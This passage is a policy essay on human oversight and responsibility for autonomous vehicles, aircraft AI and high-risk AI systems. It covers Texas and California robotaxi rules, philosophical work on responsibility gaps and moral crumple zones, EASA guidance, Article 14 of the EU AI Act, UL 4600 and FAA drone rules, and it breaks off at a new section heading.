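Robotaxi passengers haven't agreed to monitor anything, and some fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver could have shaken him awake, but someone looking through a camera may be unable to tell sleep from a medical emergency. A wrong guess either wastes a fire crew's time or leaves a sick passenger without help. Louder sounds, brighter lights and a request to press a button could resolve many cases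 before anyone calls 911.

### Emergency crews and the Texas rules

Emergency crews have to deal with driverless cars during emergencies, when they have little time to learn how. In August 2023, a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise robotaxi that had entered a San Francisco junction on a green light. Other robotaxis have stopped in front of crews or driven into emergency scenes. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links new Texas rules to such incidents.

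The rules apply to companies that carry goods or passengers without a human driver. Enforcement had begun by 2 June 2026, along with a public complaints process, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), an announcement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a company needs a state authorization and must give the Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan has to explain:

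- how to reach a support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating
- how to get the vehicle off the road and tow it safely
- how to recognise whether the automation is on
- any other hazards that the company considers necessary to mention.

These are sensible questions, but the state largely trusts the applicant's answers. The applicant states in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure, and certifies that it has filed the plan. The department must approve any complete application, and the approval does not expire. The law sets no time limit for the specialist to answer, and does not require anyone to test the plan with a fire crew.

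A company could also meet the fallback requirement, a safe stop, without showing that its cars choose a harmless place to stop. The law defines a safe stop as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. A taxi that blocks a fire engine from leaving its station could meet this definition, though other traffic laws may forbid stopping there.

The department can act against an unsafe vehicle only if its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury, a limit also stated in TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for police. Even then, the company first gets time to correct the problem. By contrast, a company that fails to report a material change in its documents within 30 days can lose its authorization immediately. A fleet that delays ambulances by two minutes on 20 occasions may never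 meet the injury threshold, because it is hard to prove what one delay did to a patient. Cities cannot add stricter rules, since the law bars local regulation of automated vehicles.

Training can fill part of the gap. *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) reports that Austin crews recently practised with Tesla's Cybercab as severe weather approached. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter cannot climb in and drive it away. But training helps only the people who attend, and a crew that comes from another county to help in a storm may never have seen the car.

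### Writing a requirement for a stranger

A requirement written for a stranger, unlike one for a trained operator, cannot rely on a manual, a login or practice, so it has to list what the person does not have. The example below, which uses illustrative figures, concerns a firefighter who finds a stopped taxi in the way.

| What the requirement must cover | Example |
|---|---|
| The person | A firefighter in gloves and a breathing mask, with no app and no training on this car |
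| The conditions | Night, rain, sirens and no mobile signal |
| What the person must be able to tell | Whether the car might move by itself |
| What the person must be able to do | Keep the car still, and get it out of the way |
| Time limits | The car locks itself in place within 2 seconds; it is out of the lane within 90 seconds |
| A backup | A label on the outside shows how to release the brakes so that two people can push the car |
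| Limits on the person's authority | Nobody at the roadside can choose a new destination or unlock a passenger's data |
| The test | People who have never seen the car or its instructions succeed on their first attempt |

The row on mobile signal matters because the phone network can fail in the same emergency that brings the crew out, as it did in parts of San Francisco during the power cut. The row on authority matters because a uniform doesn't prove who someone is, since a thief can buy a firefighter's jacket. Letting any stranger keep a stopped car still is usually safe, because a false request only causes a delay. Letting them move it is riskier, so the car could require confirmation from remote staff when it has a connection, and otherwise allow only a slow push by hand.

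The test needs many people because each participant can take part only once, after which they are no longer strangers to the task. If 59 out of 59 succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar people would. With one failure, the developer needs 93 participants for the same confidence. The sample has to resemble the people who will meet the car, so it should include volunteer firefighters from small towns as well as city crews who have already taken the company's course.

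## Responsibility when nobody was in control

Careful design and testing can reduce accidents but not prevent them all. When a driverless taxi injures someone, several people may have contributed even though none of them was driving, so it may not be obvious who should be held responsible.

### Cause, blame and liability

A person is *causally* responsible for an accident if something they did, or failed to do, helped bring it about. They are *morally* responsible if it is fair to blame them or expect them to justify their conduct. They are *legally* responsible if the law makes them pay compensation or face a penalty.

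Suppose a remote assistant tells a taxi that a lane is clear, but her screen has frozen on an old image and the taxi hits a cyclist. Her answer helped cause the crash, but it would be unfair to blame her if nothing showed that the image had frozen. A court might still make the company pay, because some laws impose liability without fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that such liability requires only a fairly simple causal link. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

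Authority also differs from accountability, the duty to explain a decision and face the consequences. A programmer can delegate authority to a software agent, but nobody can fine or imprison the agent, so accountability stays with people. A person can be accountable without having authority, as when an assistant has to answer for a car she is not allowed to stop. Saghafian and colleagues warn that operators may remain responsible even as they become less involved and understand less.

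### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. Normally, he says, a machine's operating manual transfers control and responsibility from the maker to the user. If a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. But neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine knows exactly what it will do.

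His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do in a particular situation.
3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be responsible for them.
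4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.
5. Society therefore faces a growing number of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings after installation.

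The first premise is too narrow if it considers only control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. A company likewise chooses to deploy a learning machine. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point.

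Suppose a company runs 1,000 lifts, each lift answers 1,000 calls a day, and one call in 100,000 leaves someone waiting for half an hour. The company can expect about ten people a day to be stranded, though it cannot predict who they will be. It could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, so it is responsible for deploying the lifts without that rule, even though it did not control their learned behaviour.

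Matthias replies that performance statistics do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors, so they do not settle who is responsible. This is a fair point about blame for one particular wait, but someone still decided that the error rate was acceptable and can be asked to justify that decision.

The second premise applies best to machines that keep learning in use. If a developer freezes the model before approval, as EASA's 2024 guidance requires, engineers can test the exact version that will operate, and an investigator can later rerun it on the recorded inputs. But engineers still cannot read a neural network's rules directly and have to infer them from tests.

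The fourth premise treats the choice as all or nothing. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He says a human expert cannot check every diagnosis, since the system is meant for places without such an expert. But a clinic might be able to send only the positive samples to a distant pathologist, which would take much less expert time.

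In some remaining cases, everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the harm. People already accept that nobody is to blame for some simpler accidents. In Matthias's example, a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and society bears the cost. Insurance can similarly compensate victims of autonomous systems without anyone being blamed. However, a developer might avoid looking for faults so that it can later call them unforeseeable. Developers should therefore remain responsible for faults they could have found with a reasonable test.

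It can also be hard to find out who was responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this gets harder as systems become more complex. Better records can help, but they cannot make someone who had no control responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but lacked a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it.

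The first, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those facts had been different, the system should have behaved differently. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

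The relevant reasons need not be the user's. For example, a taxi should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. The reasons also do not have to be good. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon may be under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable.

The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

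A Waymo taxi in Austin passed a school bus after following wrong advice from a remote assistant. The relevant reasons for waiting are that children may cross and the law requires drivers to stop. A developer can test whether such a taxi tracks these reasons by keeping the assistant's answer the same and changing the scene. If the taxi drives off after a "no" even when its own cameras clearly show the bus's stop arms, it is tracking the answer rather than the bus. One such failure does not settle whether the whole system meets the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for reliability.

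Tracing could fail even if everyone involved meant well. The taxi's engineers might know that it relies on a single answer but think the assistant is responsible for any mistake. The assistants might accept responsibility for their answers but believe that the taxi checks them. Nobody would then understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for it. The two philosophers describe the same division between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

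The company could address this by putting a manager in charge who knows how often assistants are wrong, how often the taxi rejects their mistakes, and that she will answer for the results. If the taxi tracks the right reasons, it can be under meaningful human control even while she is asleep. But an assistant ready to press a stop button may have no meaningful control if the image she sees is out of date.

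Users also have a duty to check a system before they rely on it. A pilot, for example, should find out before a flight whether the collision avoidance system will allow the manoeuvres the pilot may need, and its designers should make this easy to check. A taxi company could let assistants give deliberately wrong answers in a simulator to learn how the car responds.

The account leaves open questions such as whose reasons count and how reliably a system has to respond to them, so two certifiers could accept both conditions and still disagree about the same taxi. Later work has tried to make the conditions more specific. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, applies tracking to cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot.

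The tracing condition also has a loophole. Its formal definition requires only understanding, so a company could satisfy it by appointing a junior safety officer who understands the system but cannot change it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say elsewhere in the paper that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. A certifier should use that stricter version, because otherwise the safety officer may just be the person who takes the blame.

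### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. Blaming this person protects the technology's reputation but harms the person.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. It later emerged that the plant's managers had let problems with a clogged pipe continue for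 weeks instead of shutting down the reactor.

Elish finds a similar pattern in the coverage of Air France 447. News reports concentrated on the pilots, but the aircraft's design had made their task harder. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Airbus also knew that ice could block the airspeed probes on this model and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

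She argues that certification contributes to the problem. An autopilot meets its certification standards if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then cannot cope, no certified component has failed, so only the pilot seems to be at fault. This is a good reason for certifiers to test the pilot and the autopilot together.

One objection is that operators sometimes deserve blame. The operator in Tempe was not watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, although the NTSB also criticised the company. The operator had some control, so the case only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone. But her fault does not reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

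Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. She suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A few selected accidents cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. Researchers could compare whom the press blamed in the first week with what investigators later found, across a large sample of accidents.

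Finally, her article is about public blame, not legal liability. Official investigations of all three accidents identified causes beyond the operators, so there is stronger evidence that the public blames the nearest person than that investigators do.

### Three ways to allocate responsibility

Aviation guidance, British road law and American military policy each hold different people responsible for an autonomous system. The last column of the table lists what an investigator would need in order to apply each arrangement fairly, whether or not the rules require it.

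| Arrangement | Who answers | What they must be able to do | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Level 2 | The pilot or other end user | Notice trouble and override the system in time | What the display showed, when it gave a warning, what the user did and how the system responded |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised or licensed company | Ensure that the car drives safely and legally without anyone watching it | Whether a person or the car was driving, sensor data, software version and any remote advice |
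| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Judge what a weapon will do in a particular setting, and limit its use | The limits they set, what they knew about the weapon, sensor data and any orders to stop |

EASA considers that Level 2 does not change accountability from current practice, even at 2B, where the user has only partial authority. This is fair only if the user can override the system in practice. If a log shows that a pilot did nothing for eight seconds, an investigator also has to know what was on the display to tell whether the pilot ignored a warning or was never shown one.

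The UK Act moves much of the responsibility to organisations. A company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. For journeys without anyone ready to take over, the Act also provides for a licensed operator. The Act generally protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. They lose this protection if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. They also keep other duties, such as insuring the car.

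This arrangement therefore depends on a clear handover and an accurate record of when it happened. An error of a few seconds could move responsibility from the company to the driver. Under the Act, a car does not count as driving autonomously if someone is monitoring it to intervene immediately, so a company cannot use a watchful employee to make up for a car that is unsafe on its own. If a remote assistant gave wrong advice, the authorities would have reason to examine the company's training and software as well as the assistant's answer.

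An organisation can change its software and pay compensation, which an individual assistant usually cannot. However, it may treat fines as a business expense, and its employees may each assume that someone else is responsible. The Act partly addresses this by making it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer generally pays injured people before blame is established, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

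Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012. As revised in January 2023, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon should stay within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and otherwise stop or prompt for further input, but a person does not have to approve each target. Its interface should show trained operators its status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

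Under the directive, the "appropriate" level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting, which makes it hard to tell whether a commander has exercised enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whose work Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with it. A signed order would not show that a commander understood these matters, so an investigator would need the test results and warnings the commander received, and would have to check whether there was time to read them.

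## What certifiers ask about the human role

Before a system enters service, a certifier has to ask whether a pilot, remote assistant or manager could prevent an accident. Investigators ask the same question after an accident, but the certifier has no accidents to study, so the applicant has to describe what people are supposed to do and show that they can do it. Aviation has the most detailed requirements for this.

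### Cockpit rules that predate AI

EASA's rule CS 25.1302 already covers how crews and cockpit equipment work together in large aeroplanes. It requires the manufacturer to design the flight deck so that it causes as few crew errors as possible and lets crews manage the errors they still make. The rule assumes that crews act in good faith, and its part on managing errors doesn't cover lapses of skill in flying by hand.

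In its 2024 concept paper, EASA treats such rules as enough for AI that only helps a pilot notice things, such as a display that highlights nearby aircraft. It adds new guidance for AI that helps the pilot decide what to do, because the pilot then needs to know the reasons for the AI's advice. Air traffic control has fewer existing rules to build on. European rules cover controllers' stress, fatigue and rosters, but they don't require equipment designers to consider human factors.

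The new guidance consists of numbered objectives, most of them with a suggested way to show compliance. None of it is binding.

### Explanations

An applicant first lists the outputs that matter to the user's task and decides what explanation each one needs. The explanation must appear "in a clear and unambiguous form" and help the user judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests including the system's goal, the facts it considered, the source of its data and any trade-off between safety and cost. For example, software that suggests alternative airports might show the crew that it ranked one first because of the weather there, based on a forecast from an hour ago.

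The timing of an explanation depends on the action. If an AI system can lower the undercarriage, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. The user should also be able to ask for more detail.

EASA says the amount of detail in an explanation should depend on the user's expertise, the situation and how much the user trusts the system. It reasons that a trusting user may accept a shorter explanation. But trust is a poor guide, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would then see the fewest reasons to doubt it. The applicant could instead choose the amount of detail that best helps crews reject wrong recommendations, as it could for displays of uncertainty.

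Under another EASA objective, the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no method. One option is to change the input that the explanation cites and run the software again. For example, if the explanation for rejecting an airport is that the runway was too short, engineers can lengthen the runway in the data. If the software still rejects the airport, the explanation was at best incomplete.

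### Shared awareness and cross-checks

EASA wants applicants to use trials to show that the system's picture of the situation matches the user's. An applicant could pause a simulated flight and question the pilot, as in the test of drivers' awareness, then compare the answers with the system's data. When they differ, the trial should also record whether the pilot or the system was correct, because a system that agrees with a mistaken pilot would do well on a test of agreement alone.

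Pilots and controllers already check each other's most important actions. EASA wants a similar check on AI systems, which should have "the ability to request a cross-check validation from the end user" when procedures call for one. The user needs enough time to assess the proposal and, as with handovers, the slowest users matter more than the average. If a system gives controllers 8 seconds to veto a change of route but one in ten needs 12, the check gives little protection when one of the slower controllers is on duty.

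When something goes wrong, the system should be able to detect whether it has stopped working, is producing bad output, or is working with unreliable information. In EASA's example, an AI system that clears aircraft by radio should detect that its transmitter has failed. Engineers can test this by causing each kind of fault in a simulator. Unreliable information is probably the hardest to detect.

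### Dividing the work

When a system collaborates with its user, the division of tasks can change during a flight. EASA's objective is for the system to be able to "modify and/or to accept the modification of task allocation pattern". For example, a pilot might tell it to handle the radio for the rest of the flight, or to run a single check while the pilot talks to air traffic control.

After each change, the user and the system may each leave a task to the other. EASA expects such errors of omission and wants the user to have a complete list of who is doing what. To test this, an applicant could ask the pilot after each change who is responsible for each task, then compare the answers with the system's settings. The most serious mismatch would be a task that the pilot thinks the system is doing but the system has assigned to the pilot.

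EASA says that if an AI system replaces one of two people, the new procedures should be at least as effective as the old two-person ones. This standard is demanding because the applicant would need to put both two-person crews and single pilots with the AI through the same scenarios, including ones in which the AI fails.

### Speech and gestures

EASA devotes 16 objectives to communication, mostly by speech. The system should acknowledge what the user wants and "not interfere with other communications or activities", though it may interrupt with an urgent message. It should tell the user its limits, because people who hear a human-like voice tend to overestimate what the system can do.

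Speech recognition may work less well in a noisy cockpit or when a pilot is under stress. EASA wants the user to be able to switch to another method, such as a screen or keyboard, and says that muting the system is not enough. The guidance is less clear about procedural speech, which, like radio calls, has a fixed vocabulary and word order. One passage says it is not an alternative when noise or stress affects speech recognition, but another says the system should be able to switch to it when spoken communication gets worse.

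Both passages can be right if communication fails for different reasons. A fixed vocabulary may help when the system recognizes the words but misinterprets the request. It would help less when an alarm drowns out the words. The applicant therefore has to show that the system can identify why communication is failing, although EASA does not state this as an objective.

A gesture system should ignore movements that people make while talking. An applicant could record crews at work with the system on and count accidental commands. Even a low rate could matter, because one misread gesture in every 100 flight hours would produce about 50 accidental commands a day across 500 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day.

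### Errors and what trials can show

The applicant should design the system to "minimise the likelihood of design-related end-user errors", detect the errors users still make and help them recover. EASA recommends testing with as broad a range of users as possible, confirming what a user has entered before acting on it, and logging errors so designers can find patterns. The system should also diagnose its own failures, propose a solution and, once the user agrees, help carry it out.

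"Minimise" does not specify a numerical limit. EASA accepts in its existing cockpit guidance that nobody can predict the probability of crew errors, so a certifier can't ask for a pilot's failure rate as they might for a pump's. Trials can reveal common problems but not rule out rare ones. If all 30 crews in a simulator trial notice a fault, as many as 10% of crews could still plausibly miss it. An applicant would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show that fewer than one crew in 1,000 would miss it.

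For rare errors, applicants therefore need other evidence, such as a design in which one missed warning does no harm. EASA also wants organisations to monitor safety after approval. Repeated errors in the logs could then reveal a problem that was too rare to appear in the trials.

### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, as its first step towards turning this guidance into rules. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

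In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA said the framework covers human oversight, explanations and monitoring in service. Companies would have to define measurable performance indicators and keep traceable records. They could not let a safety-related system keep learning while it operates, so updates would go through a controlled process. This keeps evidence about the human role valid for longer, because a system that changed every day could soon differ from the one crews used in the trials.

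The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. The warning is reasonable for decisions a pilot has time to assess, such as where to divert, but less convincing when a hazard develops within a second or two, because a person may not be able to respond in time. The association's position would rule out much of what EASA describes at Level 2 and all of Level 3.

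A second proposal is supposed to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The rulemaking could affect the licensing of pilots and air traffic controllers, drone traffic, aerodromes and ground handling, according to EASA's terms of reference. No second AI proposal appeared in a May 2026 copy of EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, and AVweb reported on 10 September that the proposal was still to come.

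The industry standard that EASA expects to draw on is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards bodies, are writing it together. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for the end of December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

In a September 2026 paper, EASA says that a human "in the loop" is not enough. It recommends that authorities ask how the applicant has dealt with alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the human role is realistic both in normal operation and when things go wrong. For advanced automation, they should also ask who remains responsible.

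The same paper says that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool (formally show that it is fit for purpose) if someone or something independently checks all its output. This could make a human reviewer part of the safety evidence. If a manufacturer relies on an engineer to check an AI tool's calculations, the authority should ask how many planted errors engineers find. The reason is that reviewers in the Microsoft study of software agents accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

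### Remote and delegated oversight

At Level 3, the AI has full authority and the user can intervene only in an emergency, if at all. EASA's 2024 paper offers no human factors guidance for Level 3B systems in operation, because they have no end user. In June, EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03, a draft of the next concept paper. The announcement says the user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation".

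*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for these cases. EASA's announcement does not use the term for either form.

- In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them.
- In *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" stands in for a watchful human.

Remote oversight depends on alerts, because a person supervising 20 drones can't save one that is flying into a mast if its software doesn't detect the problem. The applicant therefore has to measure how often the system raises an alert when it should, and how often a person who has been doing something else then responds correctly in time. If the system raises an alert for 95% of dangerous failures and people handle 90% of those alerts, together they deal with about 86% of dangerous failures.

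Delegating oversight to a second system avoids relying on slow or distracted supervisors, but someone has to decide what that system should detect and do. Imitating a human monitor may be a low standard, because people often miss failures. A clearer requirement would be that the second system detects an aircraft leaving its approved area and makes it land within a set time. An applicant could then introduce faults into the main system and count how many the second system catches. As with any runtime monitor, the applicant would also have to test faults that affect both systems, such as a wrong map.

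According to mefby, the draft would also allow evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal work to gather data. This could show how often the system's decisions would have been right, but it would provide little evidence about the human role. Nobody relies on a system in shadow operation, so the trial can't show whether people would rely on it too much.

The comment period ended on 12 August, and EASA's September paper still calls the draft "Proposed Issue 03". Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects to approve Level 3B systems in 2050. The September paper does not give these dates.

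### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

mefby says that EASA designed both forms of oversight to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI. The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to an agent that sifts job applications, one of the high-risk uses mentioned in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The checks are suggestions.

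| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible check | If no supervisor is present |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | A recruiter knows that the agent misreads scanned CVs, and notices when rejections suddenly double | Software can detect known problems, but someone still has to receive the alert |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Recruiters review some planted wrong rejections and learn how many they missed | A software overseer does not get complacent, but may share the agent's errors |
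| Interpret its output correctly | A recruiter knows that a score of 62 is a ranking, not a 62% chance of doing the job well | A person can do this only afterwards |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A recruiter can reinstate a candidate before someone else gets the job | This works only if the agent delays final decisions |
| Intervene or stop it safely | One button stops rejection emails and keeps every application | An automatic stop helps, but a person also needs access to the control |

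For some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally also requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Most software agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many will not be high-risk, so Article 14 will not apply to them. For example, Article 14 would probably not cover an agent that moves billing records.

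Popescu (2026) explains in *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook* that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can still be high-risk if a human formally remains in the process. A company therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems just by adding a person. How people make the decisions in practice also matters.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, lawmakers have to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector. NPA 2025-07 is partly meant to do this for aviation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA representative Waller, connects the agency's ethics objectives to the Act's articles, including Article 14. The slides also move over-reliance from ethics to human factors, where an applicant can test for it in the same trials as other errors.

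Whether a system with no supervisor present can comply depends on what "effectively overseen" means. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system, which does not necessarily mean watching it all the time. Remote oversight could therefore comply if the alerts are reliable and the person has time to act. For the recruitment agent, this might mean holding every rejection for two days so that a recruiter can reverse it.

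Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which refers to natural persons. A second program can stop the first, but it can't be the person who understands and overrides it. A company might argue that the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow software to do most of the oversight, with a manager who can step in later. This argument is more plausible for reversible decisions than for an aircraft about to land. EASA may have more freedom because its aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, but it would still have to explain how an absent person oversees the flight.

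Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. This criticism is reasonable for an agent that takes thousands of actions between messages, but the stop button and the power to reverse decisions are still useful there.

Technical standards may answer some of these questions, since a company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But most of these standards were still being prepared in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report. The three drafts open for comment covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, not human oversight.

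### Road vehicles

Rules for driverless vehicles place more of the burden on the company because there may be no driver to rely on. The UN regulation on automated driving systems, approved in June 2026, covers both vehicles that need someone ready to take over and vehicles that carry only passengers. It relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests, and monitoring once vehicles are in service. By contrast, Regulation 157 sets exact requirements for the handover to a driver, such as the 10 seconds the driver normally has to take over before the car begins to stop.

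UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, also uses a safety case. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the developer's safety case can't rely on an attentive driver to intervene. The developer still has to consider passengers, pedestrians, maintenance staff and foreseeable misuse. The standard calls for independent assessment but doesn't specify how safe the vehicle must be.

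It also calls for developers to track measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case has become false. Suppose the safety case claims that remote staff answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. If they met that target in ordinary weeks but missed it during a power cut, the company would have evidence that it needs to limit the claim or add staff.

California requires permits for driverless cars, and its rules for testing without a driver have long required a communication link with a remote operator. A 2024 law, AB 1777, added duties for companies in July 2026. They must provide a dedicated phone line for emergency crews and a two-way voice link in each driverless car. When officials send an emergency message about an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars appears to break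 a traffic law.

The two-minute limit is more specific than the Texas law, which sets no response time for the specialist who helps emergency crews. But the limit applies to how quickly the company instructs its cars, not to how long the cars take to move. A taxi stuck behind another taxi could still block a fire engine after the company had complied.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach to AI in a 2024 roadmap. It plans to work within existing safety rules, start with lower-risk uses, and distinguish between AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn in service. It also warns against personifying AI and wants responsibility to stay with people.

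The roadmap is a plan rather than a set of requirements. It contains nothing as detailed as EASA's objectives on explanations or speech, so an applicant has to agree with the FAA on much of the evidence for each project.

The FAA has a clearer position on small drones. Its standard rules don't allow one person to fly more than one at a time. A company that wants one person to supervise several needs a waiver and has to show that it can operate safely. In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. These would put more responsibility on the company. An operations supervisor would be in charge overall, and flight coordinators would oversee highly automated flights.

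Evidence from ordinary days is not enough for a waiver, as the San Francisco power cut showed for taxis. If a sudden storm forces 20 delivery drones to divert and each needs 30 seconds of help from the same supervisor, the last drone waits nearly 10 minutes. The company would have to show that every drone can land safely without help or limit the number that one person supervises.

### The requirements compared

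| Regime | Human role assumed | Evidence demanded | What is left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | A pilot, controller or other user who can override the system | Suitable explanations, user trials and error logs | Pass marks, and how to show that an explanation is valid |
| NPA 2025-07 | People who oversee AI that assists them or works with them | Risk assessment, performance indicators and traceable records | The final text and its links to existing aviation rules |
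| Proposed Issue 03, Level 3 | A remote person who responds to alerts, or no user at all | Effective remote oversight or an independent oversight system, according to mefby | The final text, and how well the oversight system must perform |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person who can understand, override and stop the system | Oversight measures built into the system or assigned to the organisation that uses it | Whether software can stand in for an absent person |
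| UN regulation on automated driving | Someone ready to take over, or only passengers | Safety management audit, safety case, tests and monitoring | How many remote staff a fleet needs |
| UL 4600 | Nobody supervises the driving | Safety case and independent assessment | How safe the vehicle must be |
| California | Remote staff who can talk to passengers and emergency crews | Permits, communication links and a way to direct cars out of an area | How quickly a blocked car must move |
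| FAA roadmap for AI | People remain responsible and AI is a tool | Evidence agreed for each project under existing rules | General criteria for approving AI |
| FAA rules for small drones | One person per drone unless the FAA grants a waiver | For a waiver, evidence that the operation is safe | How many drones one person can safely supervise |

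## Does the lack of interaction methods hold back certification?

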